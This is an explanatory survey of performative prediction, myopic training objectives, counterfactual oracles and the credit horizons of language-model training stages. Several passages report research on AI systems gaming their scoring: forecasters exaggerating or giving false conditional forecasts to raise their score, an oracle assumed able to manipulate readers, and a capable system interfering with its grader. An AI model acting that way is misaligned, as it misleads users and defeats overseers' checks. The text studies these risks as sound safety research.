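The expected loss is the squared error of the forecast plus the variance of the outcome. The variance is highest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. The optimal model overstates the probability by 3.3 percentage points, which adds 0.0011 to its loss. But the overstatement also makes the event more likely, and therefore more predictable, which lowers the variance by 0.0022.

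The gain is tiny here, but it grows with the forecast's influence. At ε = 0.35, the stable model correctly forecasts 65%, while the optimal model forecasts 83%, which makes the true probability 72%. If people act against the forecast, ε is negative and the optimal model understates the probability. At ε = −0.2, it forecasts 57.1% when the true probability is 58.6%. Understating it again makes the outcome more predictable, since a higher forecast would have pushed the true probability closer to 50%.

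### When does retraining settle?

In the example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by ε, so the distance shrinks from 0.025 to 0.005 and then to 0.001. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < c/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters, c is the minimum curvature of the loss and must be above zero, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. With squared loss in the example, c and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

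Retraining may not settle if any one of these assumptions fails. Suppose the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2, and always 1 if it is lower. A tiny change in the forecast can then reverse the outcome, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. If the loss is linear in the parameters, and so has no curvature, retraining can also jump back and forth, even when the model has very little influence on the data.

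A related theorem shows that if the loss has enough curvature and doesn't change too sharply with the data, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one. When ε is small, a company that simply keeps retraining may therefore lose little accuracy.

To test retraining, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that scores 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. Applicants could respond to the scoring by altering three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could alter their records only slightly, and failed to converge when they could alter them a lot. Training with small gradient steps instead of full retraining also converged when applicants reacted weakly, although none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for that method. The condition is sufficient,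 but this result shows it can be stricter than necessary. A formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react.

### Two channels of influence

Retraining stops at the stable point because it treats the outcomes as unaffected by the forecast. If the true probability is held fixed, the loss is lowest when the forecast equals that probability. But the forecast does influence the outcomes, which adds the term −2εθ to the slope of the loss. Ordinary supervised training leaves this term out. At the stable point the term is −0.05, so a slightly higher θ would reduce the loss.

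A one-step horizon doesn't explain this omission. The forecast affects the same outcome that determines its score, so an agent with γ = 0 that maximises its expected reward also gains by exaggerating. Whether a myopic objective removes an incentive to influence the data depends on the channel:

- An answer can change later inputs. A video recommendation may shift a viewer's tastes so that next month's clicks are easier to predict. A myopic objective gives the recommendation no credit for those clicks, so it removes the incentive to shift tastes.
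- An answer can change the outcome that determines its own score. A forecast that a share price will fall may make investors sell that afternoon. The reward for this arrives within the same step, so a myopic objective leaves the incentive in place.

Even without an incentive to shift users' tastes, the recommender may still shift them by accident. In some experiments, learners with a supposedly myopic objective also exploited their influence on later inputs.

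The training method determines what happens in the second channel. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that supervised updates on the observed outcomes lead towards stable forecasts under suitable conditions. A policy gradient method instead leads towards the optimal forecast, because it reinforces high-scoring forecasts whatever the reason for their score. So does a learner that tries forecasts at random, estimates the score of each and picks the one with the highest estimate.

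| Training method | Rewards influence on later inputs? | Rewards influence on the scored outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised updates, outcomes taken as given | No | No |
| Policy gradient with γ = 0 | No | Yes |
| Policy gradient on the full return | Yes | Yes |

So supervised learning and one-step reinforcement learning are no longer equivalent when the answers affect the labels. Supervised updates and a policy gradient with γ = 0 then train the predictor towards different forecasts, even though both have a horizon of one step.

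An outer layer of training can also restore the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries many versions of a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the best total score over an episode. Even if each version uses only supervised updates, this selection favours versions whose forecasts make outcomes easier to predict.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts and scoring rules

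People who want honest forecasts normally score them with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its highest expected score when it reports its true beliefs. The logarithmic reward used in cross-entropy and the quadratic score, equivalent to squared loss, are both proper scoring rules. For both, this incentive to be honest depends on the forecast having no effect on the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the failure with a newspaper's AI system that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw money if they expect a run, so its true probability is

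f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that each comes true exactly if the newspaper prints it. The quadratic score has no preference between 10% and 90%, and rewards a fourth forecast more than either:

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
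| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The system maximises its score by forecasting that a bank run is certain, which largely causes the run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been exactly right. Retraining would avoid the false forecast but might not prevent the run, because it settles at 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above. An honest forecast can therefore still be harmful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows more generally that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when they shape the outcome, but that these predictions aren't always desirable.

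The bank run is an extreme example, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the relationship between forecast and outcome varies smoothly and has no special structure, the score-maximising forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the forecast's error is at most half its influence, which is the change in the true probability per unit of change in the forecast. An influence of 0.2, as in the coin example, allows an error of up to 10 percentage points.

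When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but it penalises the same mistake much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For example, if the influence can be as high as 0.5 and the error must stay below about 0.7 percentage points, the rule used in the proof penalises a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. A model trained on such a rule might forecast well in one range of probabilities and poorly in another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

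They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the score-maximising forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and a quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. These were toy worlds in which forecasts often had a lot of influence, so the figures show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are in practice.

### Asking about each possible response

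A forecast is performative because people react to it, so one remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each reaction. In a simplified Covid-19 example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the government imposes restrictions if the forecast probability of a wave is above 1/2, and no wave comes. Otherwise it does nothing and the wave comes. No single probability is correct, but the forecast that a wave will come without restrictions and won't come with them is correct whatever the government does.

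Using conditional forecasts to choose an action creates a new problem, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be tested. Suppose one medicine works half the time and another works a tenth of the time. An honest forecaster has an expected quadratic score of 0.50 if the doctor chooses the first medicine and 0.82 if the doctor chooses the second, whose failure is easier to predict. By claiming that the first medicine works only 5% of the time, the forecaster steers the doctor to the worse medicine and raises its expected score to 0.82. The false forecast goes undetected because the doctor never tries the first medicine.

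*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. An easily predicted outcome then gives no forecaster an advantage, because it helps them all equally. Like the other scoring-rule remedies, this changes each forecaster's reward within one step. Shortening the horizon would have no effect because it is already one step.

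### A forecast that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, go further and cut the link between the answer and the scored outcome. They consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and assume that it is clever enough to manipulate its readers if this would increase its reward. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a company's share price will be in three months.
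2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, which happens with a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The predictor is therefore rewarded only for answers that can't affect the world, so its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram. No path in the diagram runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the predictor has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

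Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased answers, which nobody read, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the answers people did read. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network predicts 6, but the company earns 7.8 once people read the prediction. If the network had predicted 10.5, the company would have earned 10.5.

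The oracle thus gives up accuracy when people use its answers. For some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future risks hopes the prediction will turn out false because people act on it to prevent the harm. For other questions, such as how many people will visit a shop after reading the forecast, the user needs a prediction that accounts for the forecast's own effect, which the oracle does not provide.

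The second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, shows that the two channels need different remedies. This oracle chooses from a short list of answers believed to be safe, and people always read its choice. They require that each answer earn reward only for its own question, because otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. This myopic objective deals with influence on later questions, but it doesn't stop a share tip from coming true because investors read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design only for questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it.

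### Is this just supervised learning?

Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the current question becomes a training example. As in standard supervised learning, the oracle's answer doesn't affect the label, and a simple program measures the distance between the answer and the label. The learning is online because training continues while people use the system.

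The random draw is the unusual part, and Dai takes the reason for it from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. That post discusses two familiar weaknesses of supervised systems: their training data become outdated, and patterns in those data may not hold elsewhere. If the draw comes after the answer and the system can't predict it, the training questions can't differ systematically from those whose answers people use, whereas they can in an ordinary dataset collected last year.

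The objections concern both the design and what a trained system would do under it:

- Feedback is scarce. With a 1% chance of erasure, 10,000 questions give only about 100 training examples. In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter adds that the zero rewards for all the other answers could mislead the learner. A reply suggests skipping the update for those answers, which would solve that part of the problem.
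- Some labels are expensive. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased.
- Other oracles can restore the influence. If several companies run such oracles with separate random draws, an erased answer from one still meets a world that has read the others. The oracles could then learn from each other's self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn similarly against putting an erased question to a second oracle.
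- The grader is a physical machine. A very capable system might interfere with it, or with the label, instead of predicting well.

Alex Turner raised the last objection in response to Dai, who had written that reward hacking couldn't happen in this set-up and later noted that he had changed his mind. A system that tries to predict the label behaves identically to one that tries to make the grader report a low loss, until the second has a chance to interfere. The erasure rule determines what the training objective rewards, but not which of these systems training will produce. These arguments concern hypothetical, very capable systems, and the experiment with 26 companies doesn't test them.

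### Performative effects in deployed systems

Real platforms already have to deal with their influence on their own data. They usually test a new recommender by giving it to a small share of users and comparing them with the rest. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that this comparison can be wrong because most of the data still come from users of the old system. The new recommender is therefore never tested on the data it would produce if everyone used it, and this typically favours the old one.

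The effect can be large enough to change a test's conclusion. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment that followed outcomes for two months. The recommender kept learning from users' reactions, and in the long run this outweighed and even reversed the intervention's intended effect. A standard test of users' immediate responses would have missed this. Learning from shifted data is enough to cause the reversal, even if the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

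Forecasters can also miss the problem if they check only their own records. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study models that learn from one group, such as an app's existing users, and then serve a larger population. In the worst case, the existing users' behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them, so the model looks most accurate on the group whose results are least informative about the population. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrate their results with real data on assignments to job training.

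The most direct check is to vary the predictions and see whether the outcomes change. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this into a statistical test and calculate how many varied predictions it needs. They find that the test works in many settings, but that the available trials can be too few to detect weak effects. In the coin example, showing one group a forecast of 0.6 and another a forecast of 0.7 changes the true probability from 0.62 to 0.64. A conventional test would need about 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

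## How short-sighted is the training of language models?

A language model changes its own inputs whenever it writes more than one word, because each word becomes part of the text that it continues. Early in training, developers score the model's prediction of each word separately, on text that somebody else wrote, which is about as myopic as training can be. Later they score the model's own answers or attempts at tasks as a whole, so training can reward a word for its effect on the result thousands of words later.

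Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual stages of training differ in what earns a score and in who wrote the text that the model continues:

| Stage | What earns a score | Where the credit goes | Who wrote the preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Each token | That token only | The authors of the training text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Each token of an example answer | That token only | The writer of the example |
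| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A whole answer | Every token of the answer | The model, after the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | The final result | Every token of the reasoning and the result | The model, after the prompt |
| Multi-turn training of agents | Often the finished task | Every turn that led to it | The model, with replies from users or tools |

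### One token at a time

Pretraining turns ordinary text into a series of one-step problems. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with the sentence about the quick brown fox. In the first example the state is "The" and the correct action is "quick", in the next the state is "The quick" and the correct action is "brown", and so on. Even if the model predicts "old" instead of "quick", the next example still begins "The quick". Pretraining is therefore supervised learning, because the model's prediction has no effect on its next input and the text always provides the correct answer.

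Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers, often written by people. It makes no difference whether a step is a token or the whole answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore the sum of their logarithms. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the token losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. Their sum is 1.02, the same as the loss for the whole answer, which has a probability of 0.36.

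Under either description, the model gets no credit for writing something that makes its own later text better, because the later text comes from the example. (Whether a model trained this way nevertheless plans ahead is a question about its behaviour.)

### Learning to steer from a good driver

A problem arises when the model has to continue its own text. Barto and Dietterich describe the same problem in a car that learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. Each training example pairs a position on the road with the driver's steering. A good driver never lets the right-hand wheels leave the road, so no example shows how to steer back. One small mistake near the edge can take the car to a position missing from its training examples, where its next action may be just as bad. The car can therefore crash even if it steers correctly in 99.99% of the driver's positions.

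Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. If a learner makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, it can make εT² mistakes over T steps in the worst case (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). If its error rate stayed at ε, it would make only εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes in the worst case, compared with 0.1 at a constant error rate.

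The worst case is when all the risk is in the first step. A learner that goes wrong there 10% of the time, and never anywhere else on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If it can't recover, each failure leads to 100 mistakes, so it makes 10 mistakes per run on average. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, the average is about 4.9, because later failures leave fewer steps to get wrong.

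Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example closer to language. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to continue from its own outputs. At ε = 0.001, their formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs and 284 in 1,000.

A fine-tuned language model is in a similar position. If it makes an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution, it has to continue from a false statement. Example solutions by careful writers contain few such slips, so they rarely show how to notice and correct one.

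Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these corrections to the training data and repeats the process. The number of extra mistakes is then at most about uεT, where ε now measures errors in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the largest number of extra mistakes that can result from one mistake, including that mistake, if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert can always recover with at most two mistakes in total, the bound in the example is 0.2. If nobody can recover, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the earlier one.

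Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on text the model wrote. It doesn't need an expert to correct each token, but the model learns only from a score.

### When length does not matter

Language models learn to write long texts by imitation, although the εT² bound made imitation look unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) offer an explanation in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They consider the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task, whereas the older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner loses at most this probability times R, the range of the total reward.

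They then prove that training with cross-entropy keeps this probability low, and that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. With N candidate policies and n complete demonstrations, the loss is at most 8R log(40N)/n with 95% confidence. For a million candidates, about 14,000 demonstrations limit the loss to 1% of R, whether each one lasts ten steps or ten thousand. An early mistake can still ruin everything after it, but such mistakes are rare enough that the total loss stays small.

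The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert. A model that is too small to imitate its teacher doesn't meet this condition.
- The complexity of the set of candidates must not grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues expect this of transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they use the same parameters for every token.
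- The total reward must have a fixed range, as when an answer gets a single score. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to the length.
- The expert must be consistent. People finish the same sentence in different ways, and imitating such an expert takes more data. The loss then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n.

The guarantee for an inconsistent expert still doesn't depend on length when each answer gets a single score. If every step gets a reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in the worst case, even if it consults the expert during training.

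In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the loss once the rewards were on a common scale. The results for text generation were similar but less clear. The researchers also warn that their theory may miss practical difficulties, such as when no candidate matches the expert.

But errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces a robot applies. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which this happens to learners with smooth policies. In one of its bounds, the error can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a cap. Without the cap, it would grow by a factor of several hundred over 100 steps. Tokens are discrete, so this result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

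### Many correct answers

Matching the expert may also be the wrong goal, because a mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions and a user needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation in a contextual bandit. The question is the context, the complete answer is the action, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The learner never observes this reward.

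Foster and colleagues assume that the expert belongs to a manageable set of policies. Joshi and colleagues object that this means modelling how particular people write, and assume only that the rule for marking answers belongs to a manageable set. They prove that, under this assumption, raising the probability of the example answers, as cross-entropy does, can fail.

For example, suppose there are two possible marking rules. Under the first, only A is correct for every question, and under the second, both A and B are correct. All the training examples show A. A policy that answers A to the training questions and B to every new question gives the examples a probability of 1, so no policy has a lower cross-entropy loss. Its answers are all correct if the second rule is the true one, but it gets every new question wrong if the first is. A learner that reasons about the rules can answer A, which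 is correct under both.

Joshi and colleagues construct a learner for the general case. If the demonstrations are always correct, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible marking rules and doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. Their result shows that the objective has a weakness under certain assumptions, but not that fine-tuned language models usually fail in this way, since a real network also tends to treat similar questions alike.

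### Changing the reward hidden in fine-tuning

Another group of proposals keeps the example answers but changes how strongly each one affects the model. Cross-entropy implies a reward of 1/p for a correct answer with probability p. Wu and colleagues multiply the update by p to cancel this factor, so every example answer has an implied reward of 1, as in reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

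In practice, they apply the correction to each token separately, because the probability of a long answer is too small to be useful. If an answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the update by that number would stop the model from learning from this answer, while multiplying each token's update by 0.9 changes little. The choice between token and answer therefore matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to cross-entropy.

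The correction mainly affects tokens that the model finds unlikely. It makes the update a hundred times smaller at p = 0.01, but only a tenth smaller at p = 0.9. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable and improves performance on new problems, because the model no longer concentrates on a few odd tokens in the examples. Their argument is plausible if an unlikely token reflects only the writer's style. But if the token is part of a fact the model doesn't know yet, the model learns that fact more slowly, by a factor of a hundred at p = 0.01.

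Qin and Springenberg (2025) also treat fine-tuning on curated data as reinforcement learning. Suppose a source produces many answers and a curator keeps the good ones, which amounts to giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Write w for the model's probability of an answer divided by the source's probability of it. The model's expected reward is the average of w times the reward over everything the source produced. Fine-tuning on the kept answers instead maximises the average of (1 + log w) times the reward, which is never larger than the expected reward because 1 + log w never exceeds w.

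If the model starts as a copy of the source, w and 1 + log w are both 1 at first, but the gap between them grows as the model improves. If the source gave a good answer a probability of 0.1 and the model now gives it 0.5, w is 5 but 1 + log w is only 2.6. Multiplying each update by w would recover the gradient of the expected reward. For a fixed source, this favours answers to which the model already gives a high probability, much like Wu and colleagues' correction, and a few answers with a very large w can make the updates noisy.

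All these methods change the weight on each example but do not change the horizon. The model still learns from text that others wrote, and its training signal does not depend on the consequences of the text it generates.

### One answer: one step or hundreds?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers that the model has written. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They first fine-tuned the model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. People then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in another set, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences. Finally, they used PPO on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored more highly.

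Ouyang and colleagues call this last stage "a bandit environment". It presents a random prompt, accepts one answer, gives a reward and ends the episode. The answer does not affect the next prompt, so the training is myopic if each answer counts as one step. But PPO treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, so a 200-token answer takes 200 steps, and the reward model's score arrives only after the last one.

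In the token view, the discount factor γ matters. With γ = 0, only the final token would get any credit for the score. With γ = 0.99, the first of 200 tokens would get 13.5% of it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO for language models uses γ = 1, so every token gets credit for the full score. The token view and the answer view then describe the same objective. An answer-level method multiplies the score by the gradient of the answer's log probability, which is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, and a token-level method with γ = 1 adds up the same terms. So training can be completely myopic from one answer to the next while still giving each token full credit for the score of its own answer.

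Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it is more natural to treat the whole answer as one step than to treat each token as a step. Adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way, so the model has nothing to react to between the prompt and the end of the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that a model doesn't need to explore how its environment works when the environment is deterministic. But the survey also notes that the token view has the advantage of accommodating shaped rewards, which guide the model along the way. The bandit view can't do this directly because it has only one reward per answer.

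The choice also affects the algorithm, because token-level methods usually train a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, which reduces the noise in the updates. A setting called λ determines how much the credit relies on these estimates. At λ = 1, a token's credit comes from the reward the answer went on to earn. At λ = 0, the credit is the token's immediate reward plus the change it makes in the estimated value. This is the shaped reward of a myopic agent, with the value estimate as the potential, so any error in the estimate directly affects the credit.

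Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value. They suggest that a pretrained model needs little protection from noise because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens.

They also compared methods that treat the answer as one action with methods that treat each token as one. GPT-4 judged whether each model's output was better than a reference from the dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the model's output, in per cent:

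| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Answer | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The first two methods give the most direct comparison of answers with tokens, and they differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. The larger gains come from RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other three answers to the same prompt. PPO's poor result on dialogue with Llama may have other causes. Its answers averaged only 17 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. A language model did all the judging, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's.

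### Checking the result

For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often replace the reward model. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for this kind of training, includes an example in its documentation that uses the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The reward is 1 if the model's final message matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

The model usually writes out its reasoning before answering, so a single step may contain thousands of tokens, all of which share the credit. A false statement earns the full reward if the result is right, and a good idea earns nothing if a later mistake makes the result wrong. These errors average out over many attempts, but each attempt provides only one score, whereas supervised fine-tuning has a label for every token. Methods such as MaxRL change how much a rare success counts, but all the tokens in a step still share the credit.

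One can even use this kind of reward in pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a 2025 paper, rewards a model for correctly guessing the next token of a text. If the model guesses immediately, this reward has no obvious advantage over cross-entropy, because the text already contains the label.

The reward becomes more useful when the model reasons before it guesses, because the text contains no labels for the reasoning. One step then includes the reasoning and the guess, and credit for a correct guess goes to all of the reasoning, starting from its first word. The horizon therefore includes more computation but no more of the text that follows, which stays the same whatever the model guesses.

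This takes a lot of computation. If a model made eight attempts at a token and wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, it would produce 4,000 tokens to learn from one. The reward is also coarse. Reasoning that raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.05 has clearly helped, but 95% of the guesses that follow it still get no reward. A designer could instead reward the increase in log probability, which is 1.6 here whether or not the guess is correct.

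### Several turns

A coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again. Prime Intellect's *environment model*, a documentation page for developers who build training environments, presents this kind of loop as the general case. The model writes a message, the environment responds, and the loop continues until a stopping condition is met or the model runs out of turns. A single-turn task is the same loop with a maximum of one turn.

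The model can react to each response, so the whole task no longer counts as a single action. If the only reward comes at the end and the developer uses no discounting, every turn gets credit for it, and the optimisation horizon is as long as the task. When an agent succeeds after 20 turns, training also credits a useless edit made in the third turn. Only comparing many attempts can show that the edit made no difference.

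Developers can avoid this noise by scoring each reply separately, but then the model gets no credit when a reply makes later ones better. Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying anything about the couple. The assistant can write a generic draft, which a rater scores at 0.6, or ask questions first, which scores 0.3. In the next turn, the assistant can revise the draft to score 0.7, or use the user's answers to write a speech that scores 0.9. If training rewards each reply for its own score, it favours the generic draft.

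A longer horizon alone doesn't change this, because the scores added over both turns come to 1.3 for drafting at once and 1.2 for asking first. If the developer instead scores only the finished speech and credits both replies with the result, asking first gets 0.9 and drafting at once gets 0.7. For training to favour asking first, the horizon has to reach the second turn and the reward has to measure what the user wants from the conversation.

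CollabLLM, a training method published in 2025, addresses this weakness by scoring each reply on its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. In the example, the questions would get credit for the better speech they make possible. Training can still use a horizon of one reply because the score includes an estimate of the future, as in reward shaping. If that estimate assumes that users always answer questions patiently, the model will learn to ask too many questions.

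## When is a myopic objective a good design choice?

Like CollabLLM's scores, feedback from people often takes the future into account already, and this is one reason to choose a myopic objective. A designer may also have too little data to plan far ahead, actions that hardly affect later inputs, or rewards so noisy that adding them up hides the effect of any single action. (Some safety researchers have a further reason, which is to keep agents from learning harmful long-term plans.)

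### When the feedback already looks ahead

TAMER is a method for training an agent with rewards from a person who watches it act. The trainer presses one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe three steps:

- Spread each key press over the agent's most recent actions, because people take a moment to react.
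- Fit a model that predicts the trainer's reward for each action in each state. This is ordinary supervised learning.
- Choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

TAMER therefore uses γ = 0. This makes sense if a trainer who praises a step towards the door is already judging where the step leads. Other projects that learned from human reward also discounted heavily, mostly with γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its weight.

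Knox and Stone considered an agent that adds up human rewards over many steps, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This can go wrong because people usually give more reward than punishment. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines per game. If a trainer is generous enough, an agent can walk in a circle and collect more reward than punishment on every lap, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

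Suppose an agent needs 19 steps to reach a goal, where the task ends. The trainer gives 1 for every step along the shortest path, and an average of 0.5 per step when the agent goes round in a loop. The two choices then have these returns:

| Discount factor γ | Go to the goal | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | unlimited |

The trainer clearly prefers the direct route, but an agent with γ = 0.99 never finishes, because finishing would end the praise.

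Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this pattern in mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They took reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents and used each model to train new agents with different discount factors. At γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models performed as badly as possible, failing to reach the hilltop within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, the agents for 18 of the models did equally badly. Yet for every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0.

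Those people had been teaching a myopic agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently, so in a second experiment 42 online workers each trained an agent that already used the discount factor under test. The agent had to get through a small maze whose shortest route took 19 steps, and training stopped once it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but its significance tests are consistent with full success for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers tried to adapt, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or above gave more punishment than reward.

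These groups were small, but the next experiment supports the explanation. Knox and Stone changed the task so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could keep earning praise. In such a continuing task, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so generous rewards do no harm to an agent that plans well. Full success was about equally common at all discount factors below 1, and most common at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 agents succeeded.

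The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. When the researchers blocked the usual route near the goal and retested the successfully trained agents, nine of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A myopic agent learns which steps its trainer rewarded but not the goal they served, so the trainer has to teach it the detour separately.

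This advantage depended on the task having only 30 states, which let the agent update its estimate for every state about 40 times per step. When the researchers restricted the agent to planning forward from its current position, the average number of steps it needed to first reach the goal rose from 93 to 272. They therefore recommended myopic learning for the applications of the time and longer horizons for research.

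### Praise as a comparison

A person's feedback may also depend on how well the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog behaved acceptably, avoiding the squares but taking a detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that round was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if acceptable and −10.8 if good.

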